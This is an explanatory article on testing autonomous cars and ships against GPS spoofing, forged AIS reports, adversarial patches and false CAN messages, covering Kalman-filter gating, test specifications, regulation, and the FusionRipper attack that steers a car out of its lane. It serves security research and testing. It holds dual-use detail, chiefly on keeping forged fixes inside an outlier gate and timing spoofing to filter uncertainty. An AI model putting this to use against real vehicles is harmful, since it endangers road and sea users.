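# Sensor spoofing and adversarial patches as tests of autonomous vehicles

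## How autonomous vehicles sense, locate and steer, and where an attacker can intervene

An autonomous vehicle is a car, ship or other craft in which software does some or all of the driving. On the road, the term covers systems ranging from lane-keeping assistants, which steer while a human driver watches, to taxis with no one in the driver's seat. At sea, it covers research boats, small ferries and cargo ships. The software depends entirely on data from its sensors and radios, and an attacker can forge some of that data.

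Four kinds of attack recur in security research on autonomous vehicles: false satellite-navigation signals, false ship-position reports, printed patterns that mislead cameras, and false messages on the vehicle's internal network. Researchers stage these attacks under controlled conditions and measure how badly the vehicle errs. The damage depends largely on where the attack enters the processing chain from sensor to steering.

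### From sensor to steering in a car

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving software, divides that software into four main parts. Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar scans (distance measurements by laser) into a list of objects such as pedestrians, vehicles, lane lines and traffic lights. Localization works out where the car is. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next, and planning chooses a path. A controller then converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle repeats as the car moves and its sensors record a slightly different scene.

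A driverless car has to know its position to within centimetres to stay in its lane, and no single sensor can manage that everywhere. In the doctoral thesis *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Shen (2022) notes that atmospheric delays and reflected signals degrade GPS, while rain, fog or an outdated map disrupt lidar positioning. Designers therefore use sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into one estimate and weights each by how much it is trusted. Of 18 fusion designs that Shen found at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, 14 used a Kalman filter.

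A Kalman filter alternates between two steps. It first predicts the car's new position from motion sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. When a satellite or lidar fix arrives, the filter moves the prediction part of the way towards it. In one dimension, with $x$ for the prediction and $z$ for the fix, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{x} = x + K(z - x), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the prediction and $R$ that of the fix. If the two are equally uncertain, $K$ is one half, and a fix one metre too far left drags the estimate half a metre left. The planner compares this estimate with the centre of the lane on its map, and the controller steers right to correct an error that does not exist. So the real car drifts in the direction opposite to the forgery.

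In the lane-centring systems that Shen describes, software crops each camera frame to the road surface, a neural network finds points on the lane lines, and a curve-fitting step joins them. The controller then computes a steering angle to steer toward the middle of the lane. A mechanical limit restricts how fast that angle can change, which in one production system was 0.25 degrees per hundredth of a second. One misread frame therefore barely changes the car's course, so an attacker has to make the misreading last.

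Not all autonomous vehicles use these separate stages. In 2022 Shen and colleagues found that industry overwhelmingly did, and that it used "end-to-end" networks, which go from sensor data to driving commands in one model, only for demonstrations. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) described an industry trend towards end-to-end designs, which may have no object list for a second system to check.

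### The same chain on a ship

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships. The code, which appears in IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111Th Session* (2026), divides control into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, which is roughly the sequence a car follows.

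*OUXT Polaris* (2023) describes a boat for a robotics competition. A Kalman filter combines satellite and motion data to estimate the boat's position and speed, while other software recognises buoys and docks in camera and lidar data. A planner draws a path around the obstacles, and controllers set the direction and revolutions of the thrusters. The Norwegian test ferry milliAmpere relies more heavily on satellites. According to *Trajectory Planning and Control for Automatic Docking of ASVs with Full-Scale Experiments* (2020), it takes both its position and its heading from a dual satellite receiver, so a false signal could in principle corrupt both.

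The larger difference from a car is how a ship detects other ships. It has radar and cameras, but it also receives other ships' reports about themselves. The system in *NavEYE* (2026) matches these reports to radar echoes, then matches the combined tracks to ships in the camera image. A collision-avoidance planner uses the resulting list, and if the list contains a ship that is not there, the planner may give way to it.

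### What each input contributes, and whether anything authenticates it

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, supply absolute position, which a receiver computes from the timing of satellite signals. Civilian GPS signals typically carry no proof of origin (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, 2026). Europe's Galileo system has carried a digital signature on its navigation data since July 2025. The signature does not prevent spoofing, but a compatible receiver can use it to detect unauthenticated data (European GNSS Service Centre, *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*, 2026). A separate service to authenticate the ranging signal, from which the receiver gets its timing, is still to come. GPS is further behind, with a US government effort still developing requirements and an implementation strategy (Hansen and Skalski, *DOT Liaisons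 to the GPS Enterprise*, 2026).

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. The IMO requires it on passenger ships and on vessels above 300 gross tons. It helps crews identify ships they detect by radar and can reveal a ship before anyone sees it. But the sender's identity is only a number in the message, and *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) notes that "Nothing authenticates that field." Engineers at the lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland have broadcast signed AIS messages at sea, but their paper, *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026), reports that the equipment on ships today cannot read the signatures. The same paper explains that a crew can check a false report of a ship by radar or by eye, but not a false report of a virtual buoy, which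 exists only on the chart display.

Autonomous vehicles use cameras to determine what a sign requires, which lane is which and whether a light is red. Authentication hardly applies to the scene a camera records, because the scene has no sender. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model miss an object or report one that is not there. The patch is physically present and the camera records it correctly, but the model misinterprets the image.

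The CAN (Controller Area Network) bus is the shared wiring on which a vehicle's control units exchange short messages, including sensor readings and commands. Every unit receives every message. An identifier at the start of each message names it and sets its priority, with lower numbers going first. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of CAN security, note that each identifier typically belongs to one control unit. But nothing prevents another unit from using the same identifier, according to *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026), and the built-in checksum uses no secret key, so it detects transmission errors but not forged messages. Carmakers can add authentication, most often with a scheme called SecOC, but in classic CAN the security code has to share eight bytes with the data. Zeltwanger (2026),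 in *EU Cyber Resilience Act and CAN*, confirms that even the newer versions of the standard contain no cybersecurity measures.

### Where the four attacks enter

| Forgery | Point of entry | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | The GNSS receiver, ahead of the position estimate | The vehicle places itself wrongly on its map |
| False AIS reports | The AIS receiver, ahead of the list of nearby ships | The list gains an imaginary ship or misplaces a real one |
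| Adversarial patches | The vision model, between image and object list | An object disappears from the list, or a false one joins it |
| False CAN messages | The internal network, between control units | A control unit acts on a false reading or command |

Forged satellite and AIS signals give the vehicle false data, while an adversarial patch makes it misinterpret what its sensors record. An attacker who injects commands into the vehicle's network can bypass sensing altogether. The brakes or steering may then receive a command that the planner never issued, even when the position, object list and planned path are all correct.

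An error that starts in one row can spread to others. Raymaker and colleagues describe a ship whose navigation system computes a false position from counterfeit satellite signals and passes it to the AIS transmitter, which broadcasts it to everyone nearby. The ship and its neighbours then both have the wrong position for it. (A crew can also falsify its own AIS reports while its GPS works normally, which Raymaker and colleagues call self-spoofing.) In cars, driving software often uses the car's position to decide which part of the camera image to search for a traffic light, so a false position can make it search the wrong part, as Shen points out.

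Attackers can also forge the echoes that lidar and radar measure. The survey by Shen and colleagues includes three attacks that inject false points into a lidar scan, the same number as use GPS spoofing, and one that creates false radar objects. The omission of lidar and radar from the four is therefore better explained by the limited reach of these attacks than by a lack of research. Both sensors time the echoes of their own pulses, so an attacker has to target one vehicle and respond to its pulses, whereas a false satellite signal covers an area and a printed sign is visible to every passing camera. Some cars also carry neither sensor; Lopez Pellicer and colleagues give Tesla's as an example. On ships, radar matters here mainly as an independent check on AIS.

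### The vocabulary of attack tests

*Spoofing* means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A spoofed car might show normal reception but a position one street away from its true one. *Jamming* drowns out the real signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable, and the car would show no position. Jamming is easier to notice because spoofed equipment still appears to work.

A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can reach and wants. In one threat model for CAN, a remote attacker has taken over a single control unit and wants to send false messages, but cannot break the network's low-level rules. Serag and colleagues found that the many attackers in the CAN literature fall into three types, according to how deep their control goes. They also found that some defences look effective only because their designers assumed a weaker attacker, so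 it helps to read the threat model before the success rate.

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker designs the forgery using knowledge of the target's internal workings, for instance by computing a patch from the exact parameters of a car's sign detector. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker lacks that knowledge and may have only a different, public detector to work with. *Transfer* is the success of an attack built on one model against another, as when a patch designed on the public detector also fools the car's. Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed, two thirds were white-box, only 9.3% were black-box, and the rest required partial knowledge. Most published results therefore involve an attacker who knows more about the target than those a carmaker would usually face.

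*Component-level success* means that one part gives a wrong output, such as a detector that misses a stop sign in a video frame. *System-level success* means that the whole vehicle, or the function the driver relies on, does the wrong thing, such as driving past the sign without stopping. Component-level success does not always lead to system-level success. The detector may miss the sign only at a distance where braking is not yet necessary, or the tracking software may retain the sign from earlier frames. Yet only about a quarter of the works in the survey included any system-level test, and for camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found no earlier system-level test of physical attacks that hide objects from driving software.

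In a *closed-loop test*, the vehicle's reaction changes what it senses next. For example, when a simulated car swerves, its next camera image shows the road from the new angle. Playing a recorded video to a detector lacks this feedback. In a *hardware-in-the-loop test*, engineers feed simulated inputs to real control units or receivers, for example by connecting a real brake controller to a simulated car.

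### Why an attack is not just another fault

IMO's code defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. Engineers have long experience with faults, which occur at random. Their usual protections depend on three statistical patterns: random errors point in different directions and partly cancel, very large errors are rare and conspicuous, and two independent sensors seldom fail together. An attacker can choose the time, place and size of an error so that none of these patterns holds.

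The Kalman filter makes the difference concrete. To keep one bad fix from throwing off the estimate, designers usually add an outlier test. In one dimension, a common version described by Shen flags a fix when

$$\frac{(z - x)^2}{P + R} > 3.841$$

Ordinary noise crosses that threshold about one time in twenty. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the prediction and the fix each have an uncertainty of 10 centimetres. The test accepts any fix within 28 centimetres of the prediction, and a fix at that limit shifts the estimate by 14 centimetres. Noise will occasionally cause a shift this large, but the next few fixes will mostly undo it. An attacker can keep sending fixes just inside the limit, always on the same side. Ten random errors in a row would all fall to the left about once in a thousand tries.

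An attack also gains more from a single fix if it arrives when the filter is less certain of its own estimate. If that uncertainty has grown to 30 centimetres, perhaps because other sensors are performing badly, the test accepts a fix 62 centimetres away and the estimate moves by 56 centimetres, so the attack gains four times as much. This happens because the filter is designed to rely more on outside fixes when its own prediction is poor.

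Redundancy has a similar weakness. If two independent sensors each fail one time in a thousand, they fail together one time in a million, and a designer may reasonably ignore that case. But this calculation doesn't apply if an attacker can interfere with both sensors, or if both inputs depend on the same source. For example, a ship's own position and the AIS reports from nearby ships can all depend on satellite signals in the same stretch of water.

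From the outside, though, an attack and a fault can look alike. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) lists innocent explanations for a single ship whose reported track goes wrong: two ships using the same identity number, a garbled transmission, a broken sensor, or normal operation. Raymaker and colleagues therefore look for many ships in one area whose positions jump at the same time, which independent faults would rarely cause. A vehicle with only its own sensors cannot make that comparison.

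## How an attack is turned into a repeatable test

A researcher who makes a car swerve by forging a signal has shown that an attack can work. Comparing two cars, or checking whether a software update has removed the weakness, requires a test that other people can repeat and judge in the same way. Its specification needs nine parts: the system under test, the operating conditions, the attacker's assumed access, the point of injection, the parameters to vary, a baseline run without the attack, the measured outcome, the pass criterion and the number of repetitions.

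### What each part settles

The system under test might be a satellite receiver on a bench, the receiver plus the software that combines its output with data from other sensors, or a complete car. The result holds only for that system and that software version. The operating conditions are the road, speed, weather, traffic and satellite reception. A false satellite fix, for example, does more damage when conditions are bad for the car's other sensors.

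The threat model specifies what access the attacker is assumed to have. The point of injection, where the tester puts the forged data into the system, need not be where a real attacker would start. For example, an attacker outside the car has to deceive the positioning receiver by radio, but a tester can produce the same false position by changing the receiver's output. This requires no transmission and is exactly repeatable. It also bypasses every defence inside the receiver, so the test shows how a false position affects the car but not how hard it is to produce one.

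The tester varies parameters of the attack, such as the speed and direction of a false drift, and also repeats the drive with the attack switched off as a baseline. Without the baseline, the tester can't distinguish a car that the attack pushed off course from one that wanders anyway, or a good detector from one that raises alarms all the time.

An instrument outside the attacked system has to measure the outcome, because a car with a false position can't reliably record where it was. The pass criterion is a limit on the measured outcome, and the tester should set it before the first run. The test has to be repeated because sensor noise and timing vary between runs. The number of runs needed to support a given claim is a separate statistical question.

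### A worked example: a position that drifts sideways

A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. The attack slowly shifts the car's reported position to the left, so the real car drifts to the right. These figures are illustrative, and no regulation sets them.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| System under test | The complete driving software, with satellite, lidar, camera and motion data, in a closed-loop simulator |
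| Operating conditions | Straight motorway at 90 km/h, dry, daylight, clear lane lines, good satellite reception, no other traffic |
| Attacker's assumed access | Can shift the satellite position sideways by any amount, and knows where the car is and which way the road runs. Cannot touch the other sensors or the internal network |
| Point of injection | Between the satellite receiver and the position filter |
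| Parameters to vary | Drift of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 metres per second, to the left or right, for 20 seconds |
| Baseline | The same drive without the drift |
| Measured outcomes | Error in the car's position estimate; time of the first alarm; distance from the car's centre to the centre of the lane |
| Pass criterion | Never more than 0.5 metres from the lane centre; an alarm within 9, 4 or 1 seconds, depending on the drift rate; the safe response in effect one second after the alarm; no alarm in the baseline |
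| Repetitions | 30 runs for each of the six combinations of rate and direction, plus 30 baseline runs, or 210 in all |

The safe response is to ignore the satellite position, use the camera to follow the painted lines, and begin to slow down. A longer test would also cover where the car stops.

The limit of 0.5 metres leaves 0.3 metres between the side of the car and the line. The alarm deadlines follow from that limit. In the worst case the car follows the whole drift, so its distance from the lane centre grows at the drift rate $r$ until the safe response takes effect. If $d$ is the largest tolerated deviation and $t_r$ the time the response takes, the time left for detection is

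$$t_d = \frac{d}{r} - t_r$$

At 0.1 metres per second, the car uses up its 0.5-metre margin in five seconds. The response takes one second, which leaves four for detection. A single deadline for all drift rates would be too lax for the fast drift or needlessly strict for the slow one. At 0.5 metres per second the formula gives zero, so no alarm could come early enough. The car can then stay within its margin only if its position filter rejects the drift, which requires a separate test.

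The standard outlier test on satellite fixes is of little use here. If the receiver delivers ten fixes a second, and the filter closes half the gap between its prediction and each fix, as in the earlier example with uncertainties of 10 centimetres, then at the fastest of the three rates the attack shifts each fix 2.5 centimetres further than the last. The gap settles at 5 centimetres, far inside the 28 centimetres that the test accepts. With ordinary noise added, the test would flag about one fix in fifteen instead of one in twenty, and the deadline at this rate allows only ten fixes, far too few to notice the difference. Detecting the attack requires a comparison with something the attacker cannot move, such as the lane lines.

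### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A wrong position, a detected attack and a departure from the lane are separate findings, and they can occur in several combinations. The four runs below are invented. The position counts as wrong if its error is larger than any in the baseline runs, and the car has left its lane once its centre is more than 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane.

| Run | Position wrong? | Attack detected? | Car left its lane? | Result |
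|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 0.1 m/s; the car follows the false position | Yes, by 2 metres at the end | No | Yes, after 8 seconds | Fail |
| Drift of 0.1 m/s; alarm at 3 seconds, camera steering from 4 seconds | Yes, by 0.4 metres | Yes, in time | No | Pass |
| Drift of 0.25 m/s; alarm at 3 seconds, camera steering from 4 seconds | Yes, by 1 metre | Yes, 2 seconds late | Yes | Fail |
| Drift of 0.1 m/s; the car steers by the lane lines throughout | Yes, by 2 metres at the end | No | No | Fail |

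If a researcher counts every false position as a successful attack, the success rate is 100%. If only undetected attacks count, it is 50%. It is also 50% if the car has to leave its lane, but only the first run meets both of these stricter criteria. Published success rates for the same kind of attack can therefore differ even when researchers agree on what happened.

The last run fails even though the car stays in its lane, because a car whose estimated map position is two metres off may later look for a traffic light in the wrong part of the camera image or miss the start of an exit lane. Another tester might reasonably pass this run.

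### What the guides recommend

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for independent government test teams, lists "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined" requirements as one of the difficulties. "The car shall resist spoofing" would be such a requirement, whereas testers can measure whether a car stays within 0.5 metres of the lane centre.

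The guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. It also recommends a mix of live, virtual and constructive tests. In US military usage, live tests put real people in real equipment, virtual tests put real people in simulated equipment, and constructive tests simulate both. Its third recommendation is to write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that tie safety claims to evidence. In the worked example, the claim would be that the car stays within half a metre of the lane centre under drifts of up to 0.25 metres per second. The 210 runs would be the evidence, and the case would have to include reasons why the simulator results also apply to a road. The guidebook is not a directive, and it excludes commercial systems not intended for military use, so no carmaker has to follow it.

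PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, worked on ways to validate the security of road transport that uses AI. For its threat analysis, *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues drew up a generic architecture of vehicles, roadside equipment and control centres, and identified the security needs of each kind of data. Satellite time and position data, for example, need protection from jamming, which makes them unavailable, and from spoofing, which compromises their integrity. The team then reviewed known threats, including attacks on the CAN bus, outward-facing sensors and machine-learning models, and selected those whose countermeasures the project should be able to check. This analysis gives testers a reason to include or leave out an attack before they write a test specification, but it does not set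 a drift rate or a pass limit.

For ships, *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) offers a checklist for red teams, which attack a system with its owner's consent. The team first agrees with the owner on scope, access and rules of engagement. It then gathers information, builds a threat model, carries out attacks and ranks them by ease, gain to the attacker and effect. Finally, the team proposes defences in a report, and the owner can ask for a retest once they are in place. The agreed access determines whether the attacks are white-box or black-box, so the team's success rate depends partly on how much access the owner grants.

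Walter and colleagues developed the checklist on an uncrewed vessel that the University of Plymouth operates for the Royal Navy. They insist on trials at sea because attacks and defences often behave differently there than in a laboratory, which lacks reflections, changing light and passing boats. To limit the danger, they tested attacks on the collision model using a smaller boat that carried a mock-up of the vessel's AI software. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the boat the system under test, so testers still have to argue that a result on the boat also applies to the vessel.

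The checklist is better suited to finding weaknesses than to comparing ships, because the red team chooses its attacks to fit each vessel. Two competent teams could run different tests on the same ship. That flexibility helps an owner find problems, but a regulator who wants to rank ships would have to fix the attacks and limits in advance.

### What the rules for road vehicles require

The main binding rule is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), usually called R155. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum writes rules that many countries outside Europe also apply. R155 requires manufacturers to get cybersecurity approval for each new vehicle type, from motorcycles to lorries and trailers, that has at least one electronic control unit.

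Annex 5 of R155 lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, including two of the four attacks. Satellite spoofing appears as an example of "spoofing of messages by impersonation", and false CAN messages have their own entry. The list omits AIS, as one would expect in a rule for road vehicles, and adversarial patches. The entries closest to patches cover interference with sensors in general and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. R155 defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a printed pattern on a road sign does not tamper with any. An approval authority could still ask about patches, since manufacturers also have to consider "any other relevant risk".

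The annex pairs these threats with countermeasures, some worded more strictly than others. To counter spoofed messages, the vehicle "shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives", while measures to detect false CAN messages "should be considered". The stricter wording is hard to apply to civilian GPS, which a car typically cannot authenticate. In January 2023 an expert from SAE International, an engineering standards body, argued that the GNSS example should wait until carmakers had widely deployed cryptographic authentication, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. That June the forum revised the spoofing examples by 35 votes to none, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records. The revision took effect in January 2024, and GNSS messages remain on the list.

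A carmaker that cannot authenticate GPS can use another appropriate measure, which R155 allows where the listed one is insufficient. Elsewhere, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources, which is how the car in the worked example would detect the drift.

Before approval, R155 requires the manufacturer to assess the risks and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, must also test a vehicle, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated high. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped either the assessment or the testing. But the regulation doesn't prescribe any particular attack or pass limit. Each authority sets its own minimum performance levels and explains them to the others through a shared database. A carmaker that rates satellite spoofing as a low risk,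 and persuades the authority to agree, could therefore obtain approval without a spoofing test.

The industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 works in a similar way. It sets out an engineering process, so the attacks a manufacturer tests depend largely on its own threat analysis. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, says R155's requirements map closely to the standard, and R155 cites the standard as an example of the risk-assessment knowledge that approval staff should have.

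Newer rules for automated driving rely more on argument and less on fixed tests. UNECE's forum approved them in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One version, UN Regulation 185, will bind the countries that apply it. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own rule-making. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement, under which UN Regulations are made, six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

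Both versions require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts. The manufacturer makes that case with claims, arguments and evidence, and regulators expect the evidence to include simulation, track and road tests. The vehicle also needs cybersecurity capabilities. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service. A worked specification like the one above would fit into such a safety case, but the manufacturer would have to propose it.

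This approach avoids a fixed list of attacks, which would age quickly and which a carmaker could tune a car to pass. But two manufacturers may present results that nobody can compare. Government experts are still working on the gaps. Documents on GlobalAutoRegs from autumn 2026 include a British paper that found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them. A Japanese paper raises concerns about reproducibility in end-to-end driving systems. If such a system responds differently to the same input on different days, a tester must repeat the test more times to separate the effect of the attack from the system's own variation.

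The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, began revising its voluntary guidance in July 2026. The proposed chapters include ones on safety cases and advanced test methods, but none is devoted to cybersecurity.

### Whether the four attacks are canonical

It would be convenient if some authority had declared these four attacks to be the standard set. The documents give them very unequal support.

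| Attack | Where it appears | What its status rests on |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | UNECE's R155, as spoofed GNSS messages; Cassou-Mounat and colleagues list satellite time and position as data to protect | A binding rule for road vehicles, with no set test |
| False CAN messages | UNECE's R155; Cassou-Mounat and colleagues | A binding rule for road vehicles, with no set test |
| Adversarial patches | Walter and colleagues; Cassou-Mounat and colleagues cover the wider class of inputs computed to fool a model | Research habit |
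| False AIS reports | Maritime security research | Research habit |

The IMO's code for autonomous ships is voluntary, so it does not change the last row much. By itself, it does not require shipowners to test their vessels against forged AIS reports or false satellite signals.

Annex 5 of R155 lists the two attacks it names alongside dozens of other threats, without ranking them higher. These threats include corrupted software updates, tampered charging settings and remote keys. Another entry describes an attacker who invents many vehicles on the road, which is close to what a false AIS report does at sea. Researchers also test attacks outside these four, including attacks on lidar. The four are a reasonable selection because they enter a vehicle at different points and have a substantial published record, but a carmaker or shipowner who tested only these would leave other known attacks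 untested.

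## GPS spoofing against a car's position estimate

The drift test in the previous section assumed the worst case, in which the car's position estimate fully follows the false satellite position. But a driverless car has other sensors that contradict the false position, and many security researchers expected these to defeat GPS spoofing. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found that the other sensors usually do, except during short periods when the car's own estimate is poor. In their attack, FusionRipper, the attacker waits for such a period and then steers the car out of its lane.

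### How the filter combines its sensors

Shen, Won and colleagues studied the position filter in Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The filter uses inertial sensors to update its prediction of the car's position 200 times a second. Small errors in the sensor readings accumulate, so the prediction becomes less certain until a position fix corrects it. These fixes come from the lidar software, which matches its latest scan to a stored map five times a second, and from the GPS receiver, which provides a position once a second. Some filters also use wheel speed, which shows how far the car has travelled along the road but reveals little about a slow drift to one side.

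The filter applies the Kalman update described earlier to every fix. In the sideways direction, it moves the prediction $x$ towards the fix $z$ by a share $K = P/(P + R)$ of the difference $z - x$, which engineers call the innovation. $P$ and $R$ are the variances of the prediction and the fix. Each correction also makes the filter more certain, reducing the variance of its estimate to

$$\hat{P} = (1 - K)P$$

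The outlier test from the first section, which engineers call a chi-squared gate, rejects a fix if the squared innovation exceeds $3.84\,(P + R)$. An attacker who makes the innovation as large as the gate allows can therefore move the estimate, with one forged fix, by at most

$$\Delta = K\sqrt{3.84\,(P + R)} = P\sqrt{\frac{3.84}{P + R}}$$

The following figures are illustrative. In both cases the filter treats the GPS fix as accurate to 10 centimetres, so $R = 0.01$ m².

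| | Confident filter | Unconfident filter |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the prediction, $P$ | 0.0025 m² (5 cm uncertainty) | 1 m² (1 m uncertainty) |
| Gain, $K$ | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Largest offset the gate accepts | 0.22 m | 1.97 m |
| Resulting shift of the estimate | 0.04 m | 1.95 m |
| Variance afterwards, $\hat{P}$ | 0.0020 m² | 0.0099 m² |

The forged fix moves the unconfident filter more than forty times as far, although the GPS signal is equally good in both cases.

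The next lidar fixes widen the difference. Suppose they are as accurate as the GPS fixes. In the confident case, the five lidar fixes that arrive before the next GPS fix remove at least half of the 4-centimetre error. If the attacker pushes as far as the gate allows every second, and $P$ has returned to 0.0025 m² each time, the error never exceeds about 9 centimetres.

In the unconfident case, once the filter accepts the forged fix, its variance drops to 0.0099 m² even though its estimate is now 1.95 metres from the true position. The gate accepts a lidar fix only within about 0.28 metres of the estimate, so the filter rejects the correct lidar fix as an outlier. Shen, Won and colleagues call this the take-over effect. In a real filter, it usually builds up over several fixes.

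### FusionRipper

Apollo's filter was a demanding target because its published average error, 5.4 centimetres, was the lowest among the fusion designs that Shen, Won and colleagues surveyed. Baidu used the filter in self-driving taxis in China but distributes it only as a compiled program, so the researchers fed it inputs and observed its outputs.

They first measured how far an attacker could move the car's position estimate. For each ten-second stretch of a drive, they searched for the sequence of forged GPS offsets that moved it furthest. On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, no sequence moved it more than 7.6 centimetres. On a four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California, the estimate moved less than 0.895 metres, the smallest error that would take a car off the road, in 76% of the stretches, but more than 2 metres in 14%. In that 14%, the error grew exponentially, and they found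 in the logs that the filter had begun to reject the lidar.

The researchers then compared the stretches to find out what made a take-over possible. Take-overs were strongly associated with the filter's uncertainty at the start of the attack ($P$ in the equations above), with an odds ratio of 21, and with the uncertainty the lidar software reported, with an odds ratio of 12. The inertial readings showed no significant association, though later work disputes this.

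An attacker outside the car can't read $P$, so FusionRipper has two stages. In the first, the attacker follows the victim, adds a small constant offset to its GPS position and watches where it drives in its lane. A well-tested car rarely drifts close to the lane line by itself, so if this one does, its filter is probably giving GPS a lot of weight. When that happens, the attacker starts the second stage and increases the offset rapidly. The attacker has to track the victim accurately and precisely control the position that the victim's receiver reports.

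Shen, Won and colleagues evaluated the attack on the Sunnyvale recording and on five drives from a public dataset by the South Korean university KAIST, three on local roads and two on motorways. For each of the six drives, the success rate is the share of possible starting moments from which the attack reached its goal within two minutes.

| Goal | Sideways error needed | Success in every recording | Average success |
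|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road: the car leaves the paved surface | 0.895 m on local roads, 1.945 m on motorways | At least 97% | 98.6% |
| Wrong-way: the car enters the oncoming lane | 2.405 m on local roads, 2.855 m on motorways | At least 91.3% | 95.9% |

Shen, Won and colleagues report that successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. With a limit of 30 seconds instead of two minutes, the average success rate still exceeded 75% for both goals. The attack needs both stages to succeed this often. On the Sunnyvale recording, the full attack reached the off-road goal in 98% of attempts, compared with 14.1% for the first stage alone, 10.1% for the second alone and 3.7% for random offsets of up to 10 metres.

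Some choices in the evaluation made the attack harder. The Korean dataset lacked the map that Apollo's lidar software needs, so the researchers gave the filter perfect lidar positions with a typical stated uncertainty. They also chose the local recordings on which the filter was most confident. But each recording's success rate in the table comes from the attack settings that worked best on it, which a real attacker would not know in advance. When the researchers chose the settings on four of the Korean recordings and applied them to the fifth, average success fell to 84.2% for the off-road goal and 80.7% for the wrong-way goal. These lower figures better estimate an attacker's chance of success against a car of a known model.

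The attack also depends on how precisely the attacker tracks the victim and places the false position. Errors of the size the researchers estimated barely affected success, but errors three times as large reduced it to 84.3% and 74.2% on the Sunnyvale recording.

In all these rates, an attack counts as a success if the error in the position estimate is large enough, so they are component-level results. They become system-level results only if the car itself moves as far as the estimate, in the opposite direction. To check this, the researchers added Apollo's steering response to the Sunnyvale recording. The success rates changed little, to 97.0% off-road and 93.9% wrong-way. They also ran the complete Apollo software in a driving simulator, where the attack steered the car into a barrier on one side of the road and a stop sign on the other. According to the project page, *FusionRipper*, the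 simulated car moved at walking pace (1 metre per second), and the researchers had switched off its response to traffic lights and stop signs to get longer drives.

Shen, Won and colleagues tested the attack on recorded drives and in simulation, not on a public road. They fed false positions directly into the filter instead of transmitting false signals, so they assumed that the car's receiver had already accepted the forgery. The next section covers signal authentication and receiver trials, which are relevant to whether a receiver would accept it.

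It is also uncertain how many cars the results apply to. The researchers attacked two other publicly available filters and succeeded every time after adjusting the settings, but random offsets also reached the off-road goal in more than 95% of attempts. Those filters were wrong by more than a metre in ordinary use, so the results are weak evidence about a commercial car. Companies such as Waymo do not publish their filters. Tesla's Autopilot is outside the scope of the attack because it keeps its lane mainly by camera.

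### Timing the attack to the car's motion

FusionRipper's first stage can take a long time because the attacker has to wait for sensor noise to create an opportunity. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, looked for opportunities that an attacker could predict. Their Motion-Sensitive Analysis Framework generates synthetic drives and measures how a filter's weighting changes as the car speeds up, turns or cruises.

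When a filter's estimate of the car's heading is wrong, acceleration adds to the error in its predicted position. Suppose the heading is wrong by one degree. At constant speed, the inertial sensors measure no forward acceleration, so the heading error produces no false sideways acceleration. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the filter treats about 0.035 metres per second squared of that as sideways acceleration. After five seconds, this alone puts the predicted position 0.44 metres to one side. The filter allows for such errors by increasing $P$, which gives more weight to GPS.

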